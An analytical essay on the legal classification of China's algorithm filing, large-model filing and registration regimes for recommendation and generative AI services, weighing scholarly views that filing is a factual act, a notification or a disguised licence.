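# The legal nature of algorithm filing in Chinese administrative law

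## What algorithm filing requires and why its legal category matters

Since March 2022, Chinese law has required algorithm filing (算法备案) from certain internet companies whose services use algorithms to select, rank or generate what users see. Each company sends information about itself and the algorithm to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办) or one of its provincial offices. The authority records the file, issues a number and publishes part of the contents. In 2023 the CAC and six other bodies extended the requirement to generative AI services such as chatbots.

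The rules use the term "filing" (备案) without specifying what kind of legal act it is, and Chinese scholars disagree about it. Some see it as information collection with no legal effect of its own, others as a licence under another name, and others as a way for regulators to learn about a technology they do not yet understand.

### The procedure in the 2021 Provisions

The founding text is the Provisions on algorithmic recommendation in internet information services (*互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定*, 2021), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办) issued together with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The Provisions are a departmental rule (部门规章), which ranks below statutes and the regulations of the State Council, China's central government.

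The rules cover more than the word "recommendation" suggests. Article 2 includes five types of algorithm: generation and synthesis (an AI voice tool), personalised push (a short-video feed), ranking and selection (a trending list), retrieval and filtering (a search engine), and scheduling and decision-making (the system that assigns orders to delivery riders).

Article 24 requires filing only from providers "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力), so using one of the five algorithm types does not by itself trigger the duty. An undated guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, tells companies that anyone using recommendation algorithms to serve users in China must file. That is broader than Article 24, which the guide relies on.

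The Provisions do not define the phrase, so practitioners borrow a definition from the security assessment rules that the CAC and the police ministry issued in 2018. Those rules cover forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming, mini-programs, and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can move people to take part in particular activities. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 解 and 赵 (2023), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, advise reading this broadly, so that a service may qualify if it faces an open, unspecified audience or has a comment box. On that reading, few consumer apps could be confident that they fall outside the definition.

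A separate set of provisions in 2022 extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", meaning the generation of text, voices, images or virtual people. The duty covers both the companies that run these services and technical supporters, the companies that supply the underlying model or tool. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) still listed both groups among those who must file as of April 2026.

The clock in Article 24 starts when the service does. Within ten working days *after* launch, the provider must submit:

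- its name
- the form of the service
- the field of application
- the type of algorithm
- a self-assessment report on the algorithm
- the text it proposes to make public

A provider must update its filing within ten working days of a change to the filed information and cancel the filing within twenty working days of ending its service.

Article 25 then gives the authority thirty working days to respond. If the materials are complete, it must file them, issue a number and publish the filing. If they are incomplete, it does not file them and must tell the provider why. Completeness is the only test in the article, which does not mention whether the self-assessment is true or the algorithm is safe.

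The secondary literature does not always reproduce the exact wording of Article 25. 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, quotes it as requiring the authority to have the provider supply what is missing. In the official text, the authority declines to file (不予备案) and gives reasons, which looks much more like a decision than a request for missing materials does.

Once the filing is complete, Article 26 requires the provider to display its filing number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information. Articles 27 and 28 separately require the same providers to carry out security assessments and empower the authorities to assess and inspect services and order corrections. The Provisions therefore provide for substantive review, but outside the filing procedure.

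In practice, providers must file more than Article 24 suggests. A provider first files information about itself, and it can file the algorithm and product information only after the authority has approved that part. The Guangzhou guide lists four main documents: a letter of commitment, a statement of how the company carries out its responsibility for algorithm security, the self-assessment report and the text for publication. 解 and 赵 describe the statement and the self-assessment as the substantive part because these cover the company's internal organisation, rules and security measures. Even if the authority checks only for completeness, it can be strict about what counts as complete. 解 and 赵 reported in 2023 that filing usually took two to three months because the authority often asked companies to supplement their files.

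### Article 17 and generative AI

国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the Interim Measures on generative AI services, took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops or uses such a system without offering it to the public there is outside their scope.

Article 17 requires providers of generative AI services with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and to complete algorithm filing, including updates and cancellations, under the 2021 Provisions. It creates no filing procedure of its own, so providers follow Articles 24 to 26 of those Provisions, including the deadline of ten working days after launch and the check for completeness.

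The assessment requirement is less clear. Under the 2018 rules, a provider assesses itself and is responsible for the result. 解 and 赵 report that in practice the police handle the assessment reports on their own platform, and that the industry ministry runs a further assessment for telecoms businesses. They thought "relevant state provisions" might cover more than the 2018 rules, and noted that there was no detailed guidance for generative AI as of August 2023.

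Technical standards supplied the detail. In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published a document on basic security requirements for generative AI services. The policy scholar Jia Kai (贾) points out in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* that this document had no binding force, but gave providers a reference for their assessments and gave the authorities one for judging how safe a service is. A national standard followed, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It sets requirements for training data, models and security measures, and an annex offers assessment methods. Its "GB/T" number marks it as a recommended standard, so although the assessment is compulsory, the standard with the fullest criteria for it is formally voluntary.

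### Algorithm filing, large-model filing and registration

In practice, a separate procedure has developed for chatbot providers, large-model filing (大模型备案), which centres on the security assessment. From Article 17 alone, one would expect these providers to assess their service and then file their algorithm like any other provider.

The *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* describes how it runs. The provider gets a form from the provincial cyberspace office, assesses its own service, and hands in the form with:

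- the security assessment report
- the service agreement and privacy policy
- the rules for labelling training data
- the list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

The provider also supplies test accounts with and without its extra moderation layer so officials can compare the two. The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the model. If the service fails, the provider revises the papers or adjusts what the model can do, then tries again. If it passes, the office sends the file to the CAC, which reviews the papers again and does its own technical evaluation before a filing number is issued.

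Under Article 25, the service has already launched when the authority checks whether its file is complete. Here, two levels of government test the product, and the guide's name for the process, 上线备案 ("filing for going online"), suggests that they do so before the public gets it. Neither the tests nor the two rounds of review appear in Article 17 or the articles it refers to. Anyone arguing about what "filing" is in law therefore has to specify which filing they mean, and much of the disagreement among scholars may come from not doing so.

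Registration (登记) is the lighter route for a service that calls a model someone else has already filed, usually through a programming interface (API). A typical case would be an online shop's assistant built on a filed model. The local cyberspace office handles registration, the provider need not submit a security assessment report, and the service receives an "online number" (上线编号) instead of a filing number.

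By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing with the CAC and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals ten months earlier at 748 and 435, so registrations have more than doubled this year. The CAC's announcement also requires services already online to display the name of the model they use and its filing or online number.

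A filing can cover particular settings as well as a particular model. In November 2026, Apple Intelligence completed filing for two more settings, tablets and laptops, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

None of these totals includes algorithm filings, which the CAC publishes in separate batches. 刘 reports 940 deep synthesis algorithms filed by April 2024, but this figure is now old and covers only one type of algorithm.

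On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single online system for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filing and closed the old algorithm filing system, according to 国家网信办's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). Its stated aims were to standardise the work and make it easier for companies to file and for the public to search. The notice does not merge the underlying duties. Article 24 of the 2021 Provisions, however, names the old system as the one providers are to use.

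In July 2026 the CAC reopened consultation on a revision of the Internet Information Services Measures, the State Council regulation that has governed online services since 2000. The draft would add a section on "intelligent information services", according to 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). It would also require a security assessment of any service with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities, according to 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). The CAC's own rules on algorithms and generative AI already impose this duty, but the revision would put it in a State Council regulation.

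### The legal categories

Chinese administrative law classifies authorities' actions by their legal effect, and the dispute over algorithm filing is about which category it belongs to.

An administrative licence (行政许可) is the most firmly defined category. Under Article 2 of the Administrative Licensing Law, an authority grants one when it permits someone to engage in a specific activity after receiving their application and examining it according to law. A driving licence is an everyday example, because driving without one is unlawful and the permission comes only after a test.

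In administrative confirmation (行政确认), an authority recognises a status or fact that already exists, rather than granting permission, and others must then respect the recognition. For example, when a labour office determines that a worker's injury happened on the job, the employer and the insurance fund must respect the finding. Some scholars classify filing as administrative confirmation. According to Liu (刘), they argue that publication acknowledges the provider in the name of the state, so that users learn of the filing and respect it. Liu replies that an authority which checks only the form of a file has confirmed nothing about its content. This reply is persuasive for algorithm filing as Article 25 describes it, but much less so for large-model filing, where officials have tested the model.

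An administrative factual act (行政事实行为) is conduct by which an authority does not intend to create, change or end anyone's rights or duties. For example, when a city government issues a storm warning, people may stay at home, but their rights and duties do not change. 刘 classifies algorithm filing as a factual act, after also rejecting the view that it is merely a notice from the company to the government.

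Administrative filing (行政备案) is harder to categorize because no general statute defines it. It is a practice, found in many Chinese laws, of submitting information to an authority for the record. Landlords and tenants, for example, must file their lease with the local housing authority, but the lease binds them even if they don't. The word "filing" describes what the citizen does but not what the authority does in return, so it can mean simple record-keeping in one field and something close to a permit in another.

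Drafters can distinguish filing from permission when they want to. 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), the draft revision mentioned above, requires operators to obtain approval (核准), and a licence if their service counts as a telecoms business, before they may run an internet information service. They must then file with the police within thirty days after the service connects to the network.

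The legal category of algorithm filing affects who may create the duty, what the authority may examine, and whether a company can challenge a refusal. A departmental rule like the 2021 Provisions cannot create a licence, but the limits on creating a filing duty are looser. A licensing authority may assess applicants against the conditions in the law and reject those who do not meet them. An authority that only records filings may check only that the file is complete (formal review), unless it has some other legal basis for judging whether the content is true, lawful or safe (substantive review). Refusing a licence is a decision about the applicant's rights, so the applicant can challenge it through administrative reconsideration or in court. If filing is only a factual act, the authority can argue that its refusal changed nobody's rights and so cannot be reviewed, even where the company cannot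 in practice offer its service without a filing number.

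## Filing as information collection and as a way for regulators to learn

### Liu Tianlong's case for a factual act

Liu Tianlong, a master's student in AI law in Chongqing, makes the fullest argument that algorithm filing changes nobody's rights. Liu's 2025 article divides earlier scholarship into four views. On the licence view, filing is how a provider gets permission to enter the market. On the confirmation view, filing is the state's public acknowledgement of the provider, which others must respect. On the notice view (行政告知说), filing is a message from the provider to the government. The authority must accept any file that meets the requirements, but it does not thereby take on the algorithm's risks or excuse the provider from later liability. On the factual-act view, which Liu adopts, the authority gathers and archives material for possible later use, and only its later decisions affect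 anyone's rights.

The last two views are compatible, since notice describes what the provider does and archiving describes what the authority does with the result. Liu rejects the notice view as one-sided because filing also serves supervision by letting regulators trace how a company designed and tested its algorithm. This reason is weak because the 2021 Provisions deal with security assessments and inspections in separate articles.

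Much of the debate is older than algorithm filing. For the licence view, Liu cites Zhang Shangzhuo's 1991 survey of administrative law and Zhang Bo's 2017 article on licence-like filing. For the factual act view, he cites a 2012 book on administrative filing by Zhu Zuixin and Liu Yunfu and a 2015 article by Xu Jingbo. The notice view is the only one for which he cites works about algorithms, by Sun Qingbai (2020) and by Yue Ping and Miao Yue (2021), both published before the Provisions took effect. The four views are therefore largely Liu's own application of existing doctrine to a new procedure. By 2025 there was also scholarship on algorithm filing itself, including two articles titled *论算法备案制度*, by Xu Ke and Liu Chang (2022) and by Zhang Jiyu (2023). Liu cites both articles but doesn't assign them to any of the four views.

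The age of the sources matters most for the confirmation view. Liu takes this view from Chen Wenqu and Zheng Ning's 2009 article on homeowners' committees, which file their formation with the local authorities. According to Wang Youhai's *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径* (2023), Chinese courts often treat that filing as confirmation. This makes sense for a committee, because neighbours and contractors need to know who may act for the building, but there is no comparable question about anyone's status to settle in an algorithm filing.

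Liu asks whether an official act directly produces a legal effect, a test he takes from a 2002 textbook by Zhang Shuyi. He argues that algorithm filing does not, because the authority only collects and publishes information after a formal check, and the provider's rights and duties don't change. Providers who fail to file or file improperly face penalties, but Liu treats those as a separate matter.

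He is probably right about the penalties. If a taxpayer files no return, the fine is for breaching the duty to file, and we cannot infer from it the legal nature of what the tax office does with the returns it receives.

Refusals are harder for Liu to explain. When the authority declines to file under Article 25, the provider has not met its filing duty and has no number to display. Acceptance also has an effect, because the Article 26 duty to display the number begins only once filing is complete. Although these effects are small, they still count under Liu's test.

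Several local governments also tie subsidies to completed filings, and Shenzhen's can reach RMB 1 million per algorithm, according to Pi, Li and Singh's *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026). Liu could fairly answer that this financial benefit comes from the subsidy rules, not from the filing.

The rest of Liu's article is a bigger problem for his argument. He describes the current rules as setting a "safety threshold" (安全门槛) for entry to the algorithm market. He also wants regulators to examine filings strictly and approve them before launch, because under a merely formal review the risks may spread before anyone is held responsible. He cites Articles 24 and 25 to support this, although the deadline in Article 24 falls after launch. He would go further and require an "algorithm licence" (算法许可) for some uses, such as art editing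 and film-making with generative AI, and for algorithms that are too hard to explain.

Liu does not distinguish between the factual act as a description of current law and the approvals as a proposal for reform, which could reconcile the two halves of his article. He rejects the view that filing is a licence partly because an entry threshold would hold back technology, but this objection applies equally to his own proposals. If lawmakers adopted them, filing would also stop being a factual act by his own test, since the authority would decide whether a provider could launch. His classification therefore holds only while review stays formal. It is a reasonable description of algorithm filing (leaving aside refusals), but not of large-model filing.

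### Wang Youhai's alternative

Wang, a doctoral student at China University of Political Science and Law when he published his article, writes about administrative filing in general and does not discuss algorithms. He counts about 110 statutes and 270 State Council regulations on filing that were in force in May 2022. Courts disagree about what filing is and have called it a factual act, a confirmation and a registration.

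Wang calls filing an administrative act without a settled form (未型式化行政行为), meaning one that has legal significance but whose binding content and scope remain unclear. He thinks scholars are wrong to try to fit filing into an existing category.

He gives two reasons why filing is not a factual act. First, filing has legal force, because the law obliges one side to file and the other to handle the filing. Here he draws on the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who located the coercive element of law in the sanctions its rules prescribe. Second, filing has legal effects, because it obliges the filer to report and to keep meeting the filing requirements afterwards.

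Both reasons concern the duty to file, whereas Liu is mainly concerned with what the authority does when it receives a file. The rules create that duty before anyone files, so one could accept everything Wang says about it and still regard recording a file as a factual act. The details of algorithm filing support Wang better than his general argument does, because Article 25 provides for a refusal with reasons and Article 26 attaches a new duty to acceptance. The disagreement between Wang and Liu may also be partly about labels, as Wang acknowledges that acts without a settled form are sometimes lumped together with factual acts.

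Wang's distinction between filing and licensing is more useful. A licensing system starts from a general prohibition, which the authority lifts for those who qualify. Filing starts from a positive duty under public law (公法上的积极作为义务). People may go ahead with the activity, but they must report it so that the authority can supervise them. Algorithm filing as written fits the description of filing, since a provider may launch first and file afterwards, and the rule does not appear to contain a general prohibition.

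Wang then sorts filings by when they take place and how closely the authority examines them. The examples in the table are his.

| | Formal review | Substantive review |
|---|---|---|
| Before the activity | Preventive filing (预防型备案): a maker of the lowest class of diagnostic reagents files the product before producing it | Licence-type filing (许可型备案): a food producer must pass an expert review before it may export |
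| After the activity starts | Notification filing (告知型备案): the parties to a patent licensing contract report it | Meta-regulatory filing (后设型备案): a financial holding company reports the appointment of a senior manager |

In the meta-regulatory type, companies supervise themselves and the authority then checks how well they have done it. A financial holding company, for example, chooses its own managers and files each appointment within five days, after which the regulator can act against anyone unsuitable. Wang recognises three of the four types as true filing but regards the licence-type as a licence in substance, and he argues that lawmakers should either abolish it or openly convert it into a licence.

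By these criteria, algorithm filing as written is a notification filing, because providers file after launch and the authority checks only that the filing is complete. It also partly fits the meta-regulatory type, since providers must assess their own algorithms, although any substantive review happens outside the filing procedure. Large-model filing belongs to the type that Wang excludes if officials do test the model before its public release.

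Wang warns that notification filings can turn into licences when officials keep using their old approval procedures under the new name. There are some signs of this in algorithm filing. For example, officials separately approve a provider's information about itself and repeatedly ask for more material.

### Filing as a way for regulators to learn

Other writers start from the problem that regulators know much less about algorithms than the companies that run them. Sheehan and Du (2022), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, make this point most clearly in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*. Before the registry, they write, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". They argue that even a skeletal picture of the country's influential algorithms could show the CAC where it lacked information and give it a basis for demanding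 more. They compare this with China's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which looked clumsy until officials understood the industry well enough to tighten the rules.

Chinese authors make similar arguments. Liu links filing to "agile governance" (敏捷治理), the idea that regulators should continually adjust their rules as a technology changes. In his account, providers report the difficulties they meet while filing, and regulators correct the rules in response. Cui Dong and Xia Yupei (2024) argue in *算法透明的困境及规制路径研究* that filing lets regulators learn an algorithm's underlying logic and so become better at regulating. They add that filing identifies the responsible party and preserves evidence before any harm occurs.

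These accounts explain what filing is for and are compatible with several legal categories. An authority can learn from a licence application as well as from a notification. Wang himself says that both licensing and filing involve collecting information, but that a licensing authority uses it to decide whether the applicant qualifies, while a filing authority uses it for later supervision.

Authors who agree that filing should collect information can disagree about how regulators should review it. Cui and Xia want regulators to check the content of filings against technical standards, because they think regulators who check only the form cannot understand the important facts about an algorithm. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, an article on filing for generative AI, also emphasises collecting and disclosing information. But it proposes that the law confirm the authority's duties as receiving the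 materials and checking the procedure, with inspections and credit ratings for companies as separate tools.

Officials can learn from a self-assessment without having the power to reject it, which weakens Cui and Xia's argument for substantive review. Formal review only stops officials from refusing a file because they dislike its contents. Cui and Xia's argument is stronger on false and outdated information, since companies decide what to write and their algorithms keep changing after they file. Cui and Xia therefore want regulators to examine the models themselves and order a new filing when they find a change. Under the Provisions, regulators could look for such changes through inspections, without turning filing into an approval.

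The purpose of filing can still help to interpret the rules. If the CAC mainly wants to learn, it makes little sense to refuse a filing because the algorithm looks risky, since risky algorithms are the ones it most needs to know about. Filing after launch makes more sense, because by then the service has real users. According to Pi and colleagues, the filing form has a field for the number of monthly active users, which a service does not have before it launches.

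Filing also has an official enforcement purpose. The 2021 policy document that first proposed algorithm filing directed regulators to severely punish any violations they discovered during filing work. This can work against the aim of learning, because a company that expects its self-assessment to be used as evidence against it has a reason to write as little as it can.

### What the registry collects

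The public part of the registry reveals very little. The CAC published the first thirty filings in August 2022, and most were a single page with six short answers. Sheehan and Du cite Weibo's description of its "hot search" algorithm, which they say someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed. Weibo said the algorithm adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

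They then read the user manual for the filing system, including its screenshots, and found that the CAC was asking for considerably more than it published. Providers had to:

- name every dataset they had used to train the model, whether open-source or their own, and give its source
- state whether the algorithm's inputs included biometric or other personal information
- upload the security self-assessment as a separate document

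The manual also listed sections on the algorithm's strategy and risks but did not include screenshots of those pages. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies were handing over their code, although some observers had assumed they were.

They also doubted whether the CAC had the expertise to use what it received. They cite a report that staff of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to officials at a meeting. This was the situation in 2022, and the CAC may have learned a good deal since.

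The questions have become more detailed. Pi and colleagues, who studied official documents and published entries up to late 2025, found seven self-assessment templates for different kinds of algorithm, although Article 2 of the Provisions lists only five types. Search and filtering now have separate templates, as do companies that offer generative AI to users and companies that supply the underlying technology. Only the template for scheduling algorithms requires an evaluation of the algorithm's decisions, and only the generative AI templates require data security measures. Regulators could hardly have written these templates without knowing something about the technology, but they may have learned what to ask from sources other than the filings.

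Filings can also be informative in aggregate, even when each one contains little information. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. About three quarters of the organisations had filed a single algorithm, while Tencent had filed 33 and ByteDance 23. Generative AI services and the companies supplying their technology accounted for about 87% of the entries. These figures come from the published part of the filings, and the CAC can presumably learn more from the full files. But Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials check the submissions, or whether they have the capacity to assess them.

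There is less evidence that the CAC revises its rules because of what it learns from filings. Pi and colleagues describe the system as "regulatory scaffolding", to which regulators have added one requirement after another:

- they extended filing from recommendation algorithms to synthetic media and generative AI
- in 2025 they built the labelling of AI-generated content into the filing procedure
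- that December they published draft rules for human-like AI services that again required filing

This shows that filing is easy to extend, but not that the filings prompted the extensions. Liu describes the 2023 measures on generative AI as a response to ChatGPT, which is a simpler explanation than the CAC having learned something from the filings. Neither Sheehan and Du nor Pi and colleagues identify a rule that the CAC changed because of a filing.

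The British register that Pi and colleagues use for comparison comes closer to pure information disclosure. It covers algorithms in the public sector, and central government departments have had to use it since February 2024. They publish descriptions of their own tools. No regulator reviews the entries, and departments face no penalty for deploying a tool without registering it. The requirement rests on administrative guidance, not statute. Pi and colleagues nevertheless find that this register, like the Chinese one, gives an overview of which algorithms are in use. Two registers with very different legal foundations can therefore both support learning, which is further evidence that learning is a function of registers and not a legal category.

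The British case also shows why a register meant only for information might need penalties. In 2022 two police forces registered a tool for predicting further domestic abuse. In the entry, they listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the forces had put the tool on hold, but the entry did not include the assessment or mention the change. A duty to supply information achieves little if nobody enforces it, so China's penalties for failing to file do not by themselves make filing a licence.

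Pi and colleagues call the Chinese system "pre-market approval" and write that deploying a service without a filing number is illegal. For algorithm filing, this is hard to reconcile with Article 24, which sets the filing deadline after the service launches. They use one name, "Beian", for algorithm filing, large-model filing and registration, but "pre-market approval" describes some of these better than others. Their comparison of the two filing procedures lists only a procedural check for algorithm filing, but a substantive review for large-model filing. They also note that the offline part of large-model filing has no explicit legal basis.

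## Filing as a disguised licence

An authority that requires companies to get its approval before entering a market is running a licensing system, even if it calls the approval a filing. The Chinese term for this is 变相许可 (disguised licence), and the State Council has forbidden it. If Pi and colleagues are right that China's algorithm filing system is "pre-market approval", the CAC may be breaking that ban.

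### The argument and its supporters

The argument has three premises:

- A licence is permission to do something, which an authority gives after an application and an examination.
- A service cannot in practice operate without a filing.
- The authority examines the content of a file and can refuse it.

If all three are true, filing is a licence whatever the rules call it.

Few people would dispute the first premise, which paraphrases Article 2 of the Administrative Licensing Law. Shen Kui (2014), a law professor at Peking University, goes a little further in *解困行政审批改革的新路径*, reading the definition as covering approvals that lift a ban or restriction on people's freedom to act. On that reading, a licence requires a prior ban or restriction, and it is not obvious that one exists for algorithm filing.

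Filing can be a disguised licence even if its purpose is to collect information. Colin Scott's *作为规制与治理工具的行政许可* (2014) lists information collection among the mechanisms of licensing, along with control of entry, supervision of conduct and enforcement. Control of entry is the one that a mere filing should lack.

Liu sets out the licence view of algorithm filing but names nobody who has applied it to algorithms. As he describes it, the provider submits details of its algorithm and product, the authority confirms them, and an unfiled algorithm may not enter the market. His sources, Zhang Bo's 2017 article and the 1991 survey, concern administrative filing in general. So does a 2005 article by Zhou Hanhua, which Wang cites for the view that filing is one of four grades of licence, which differ in how much discretion officials have. Pi and colleagues do write about AI, but they compare registers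 and don't test the Chinese one against the Licensing Law.

The concern in the general literature was based on real abuses. In 2020, according to Wang, the market regulator in the city of Hefei used a notice to ban companies from maintaining lifts there unless they had filed with it. The city of Hebi was more open about treating filing as a licence. Its 2015 list of administrative licences included "filing certificates" for buying certain chemicals that can be used to make drugs.

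### The ban on disguised licences

The main prohibition is in Article 39 of the Regulation on Optimizing the Business Environment (*优化营商环境条例*; State Council, 2019), which took effect in January 2020. It bars authorities from creating or implementing disguised licences through filing, registration, catalogues, annual inspections, certification or "any other form". Article 40 provides for a public list of licences and forbids authorities to operate unlawful ones outside it. Authorities and officials who break the ban are liable under Article 69.

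The State Council had been cutting approvals for years, but Shen complained in 2014 that authorities were still adding new ones, often covertly. In *国务院关于第六批取消和调整行政审批项目的决定*, the State Council (2012) cancelled or adjusted 314 approvals and told departments not to create others, openly or in disguise, without a basis in laws or regulations. This prohibition expressly covered approvals created by rules (规章), the category to which the 2021 Provisions belong.

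Article 19 of the State Council's 2019 Regulation lists replacing approvals with filings as one way to make things easier for businesses, so the State Council does not object to filing itself. But the change does not help businesses if officials treat the filings as approvals.

Two other instructions make the ban more precise. A 2016 State Council document on fair competition, which Wang quotes, forbids any approval "or prior filing procedure" that has no basis in laws or regulations. That wording could cover a filing that companies must complete before launch, even if officials check only its form. In January 2022, the State Council's General Office added that a requirement outside the licence list is a disguised licence if an authority calls it filing or something similar but makes people apply for and obtain approval before they may act.

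Guides, notices and other documents that rank below rules also face strict limits. *国务院办公厅关于加强行政规范性文件制定和监督管理工作的通知* (General Office of the State Council, 2018) prohibits them from creating licences. Article 64 of the 2019 Regulation also stops them from setting conditions for market entry without a basis in laws, regulations or State Council decisions and orders. These limits matter most for large-model registration, which the Interim Measures on generative AI do not mention.

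Article 39 bans both creating a disguised licence and implementing one. Officials can therefore break the ban by treating filing as a licensing procedure, even if the rule they are applying creates a genuine filing duty.

### Operating without a filing

For an ordinary recommendation algorithm, the second premise is wrong. A short-video app can launch its feed on Monday and file the following week. The filing procedure does not require the provider to switch the feed off while waiting for the authority's response.

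Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru (2024), of the law firm Guantao, report in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?* that the Huawei, OPPO, Tencent, vivo and Xiaomi app stores all required apps with deep synthesis or generative AI to complete algorithm filing before listing. Developers of these apps therefore have to file before they launch, instead of afterwards as Article 24 provides. The stores did not yet require filing for other types of algorithm, although Wang and Yang thought they might later.

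A website doesn't need an app store, but regulators can act against it directly. In July 2024 the Chongqing cyberspace authorities summoned the operators of several websites, including 灵象智问AI, for offering generative AI without security testing and filing, and ordered them to stop the service immediately. This is the best evidence for the second premise, because the order came from the authorities. But the sites hadn't gone through security testing either, so it is unclear whether the missing filing alone would have led to the order. Wang Yuwei and Yang note that officials published few details and that the exact grounds have to be inferred.

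A better-known episode from 2023 is weaker evidence because its link to filing is uncertain. On 31 July, according to 解 and 赵, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. Kawashima Fujio (2025), of Kobe University, identifies the store as Apple's in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* and cites a press report of more than 100 removals. Wang Yuwei and Yang mention unnamed people who thought the removals might be connected to the apps' lack of a filing.

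Apple gave developers a different reason. In a message that 解 and 赵 reproduce, it said that the government was tightening its supervision of deep synthesis and generative AI, including ChatGPT. It added that such technology must meet the licensing requirements for operating in China, including a licence from the industry ministry, and that the developer's app did not meet them. The industry ministry does not run algorithm filing, and the licence was probably an ordinary telecoms one. But Apple also referred developers to the deep synthesis rules, which contain a filing duty, so filing may have played some part.

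The apps' connection to ChatGPT may have mattered more than their paperwork. Kawashima cites a February 2023 press report that Chinese authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group to stop offering access to ChatGPT on their platforms. He found no published rule for this order and thinks the restriction on foreign models continued in practice. If so, a completed filing might not have protected the apps.

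The same press report said that Chinese companies had to notify regulators before launching ChatGPT-like services. Kawashima believes the Interim Measures absorbed this practice. Regulators therefore seem to have expected advance notice of chatbots before any rule on generative AI existed. This may explain why large-model filing takes place before launch, although Article 24 provides otherwise.

An app that calls someone else's filed model cannot simply rely on that model's filing. 解 and 赵 warned in 2023 that a company that connects to another firm's model through an API, or repackages it, may itself count as a provider. Such apps now register and receive an 上线编号 ("online number"). The name suggests permission to go online, but there is much less evidence that authorities stop apps solely because they haven't registered.

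### Review and refusal

On paper the third premise fails for algorithm filing, because Article 25 lets officials check only whether a file is complete.

Filing took two to three months in 2023, against a limit of thirty working days. Some of the delay arose because, according to 解 and 赵, the CAC published completed filings only every two or three months, and by August 2023 a backlog of applications was holding up the latest batch. The delay could also suggest that officials were scrutinising filings more closely, but repeated requests for more material are better evidence of this, especially if they concern the self-assessment and not missing pages.

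Evidence on refusals is scarce. Wang Yuwei and Yang counted 1,919 published deep synthesis filings and 448 other algorithm filings by August 2024. The published lists contain only successful filings, so they cannot show how many companies the CAC turned down or how many gave up. Neither law firm describes an individual refusal.

Large-model filing is different because the procedure includes a test that the product can fail. The Guangzhou guide calls the provincial stage "approval" (审批), a term that, as Shen notes, includes licensing but is broader. A provider that passes this stage but fails the national review must file again. A city's guide is weak authority for what the law requires, though it is reasonable evidence of what companies should expect.

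Officials also appear to test models' output. According to a July 2024 *Financial Times* report cited by Kawashima, they checked before public release whether models refused questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown or Xi Jinping's resemblance to Winnie the Pooh. The February 2024 document on basic security requirements, which he regards as the working guideline for the Interim Measures, also sets standards for training data. Companies must check each source before and after collecting from it, and may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. An official who applies these standards is judging the substance of the service.

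Official assessment has a narrower precedent in a 2017 CAC rule on online news, which 解 and 赵 describe. The rule requires news services to assess certain new technologies themselves and then ask the cyberspace authorities to organise a further assessment. Article 17 of the Interim Measures is worded so vaguely that it is hard to tell whether it was meant to require official testing of every public chatbot.

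Registration involves more review than its name suggests. The Guangzhou guide's list of documents exempts registrants only from the security assessment report. They still submit blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts, and receive a number after passing review. But the guide does not explain how thoroughly officials test an app whose underlying model has already passed, or what would make them reject it.

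### Replies to the argument

One reply to the licence view is that the authority carries out only formal review. Liu makes this point against the confirmation view, but it works equally well here. For recommendation algorithms, he is right about the text. If officials use requests for more material to force changes in an algorithm, they exceed their powers under Article 25, but this would be a fault in how they apply the procedure. The reply fails for large-model filing, where officials test the product at two levels. For registration, whether it holds depends on what officials do with the test accounts.

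Another reply draws on Wang's distinction that a licence lifts a general prohibition and filing does not. Neither the 2021 Provisions nor Article 17 of the Interim Measures contains such a prohibition.

Article 23 of the Interim Measures supports this reading. It requires providers of generative AI services to obtain a licence where laws or administrative regulations call for one. The drafters thus dealt with licences separately from filing and left it to higher-ranking law to create them. Legal scholars have made the same distinction in their proposals for a general AI law. A model law published in August 2023 combines a negative list with a permit that, Kawashima notes, only Chinese legal entities could apply for. A competing draft from March 2024, which Liu quotes, would instead require providers of "critical AI" to file within seven working days after the authorities notify them of that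 status.

Article 23 is good evidence of what the drafters intended, but not evidence that officials have kept to it. The ban on disguised licences would be pointless if an authority could escape it by leaving the prohibition out of the written rule. If officials test chatbots before release, withhold a filing number from those that fail and close down those that launch anyway, companies face a prohibition in practice. For large-model filing, the reply therefore holds as an interpretation of Article 17 but not as a description of the procedure. The stronger charge is that the CAC implements a disguised licence, not that the Interim Measures created one.

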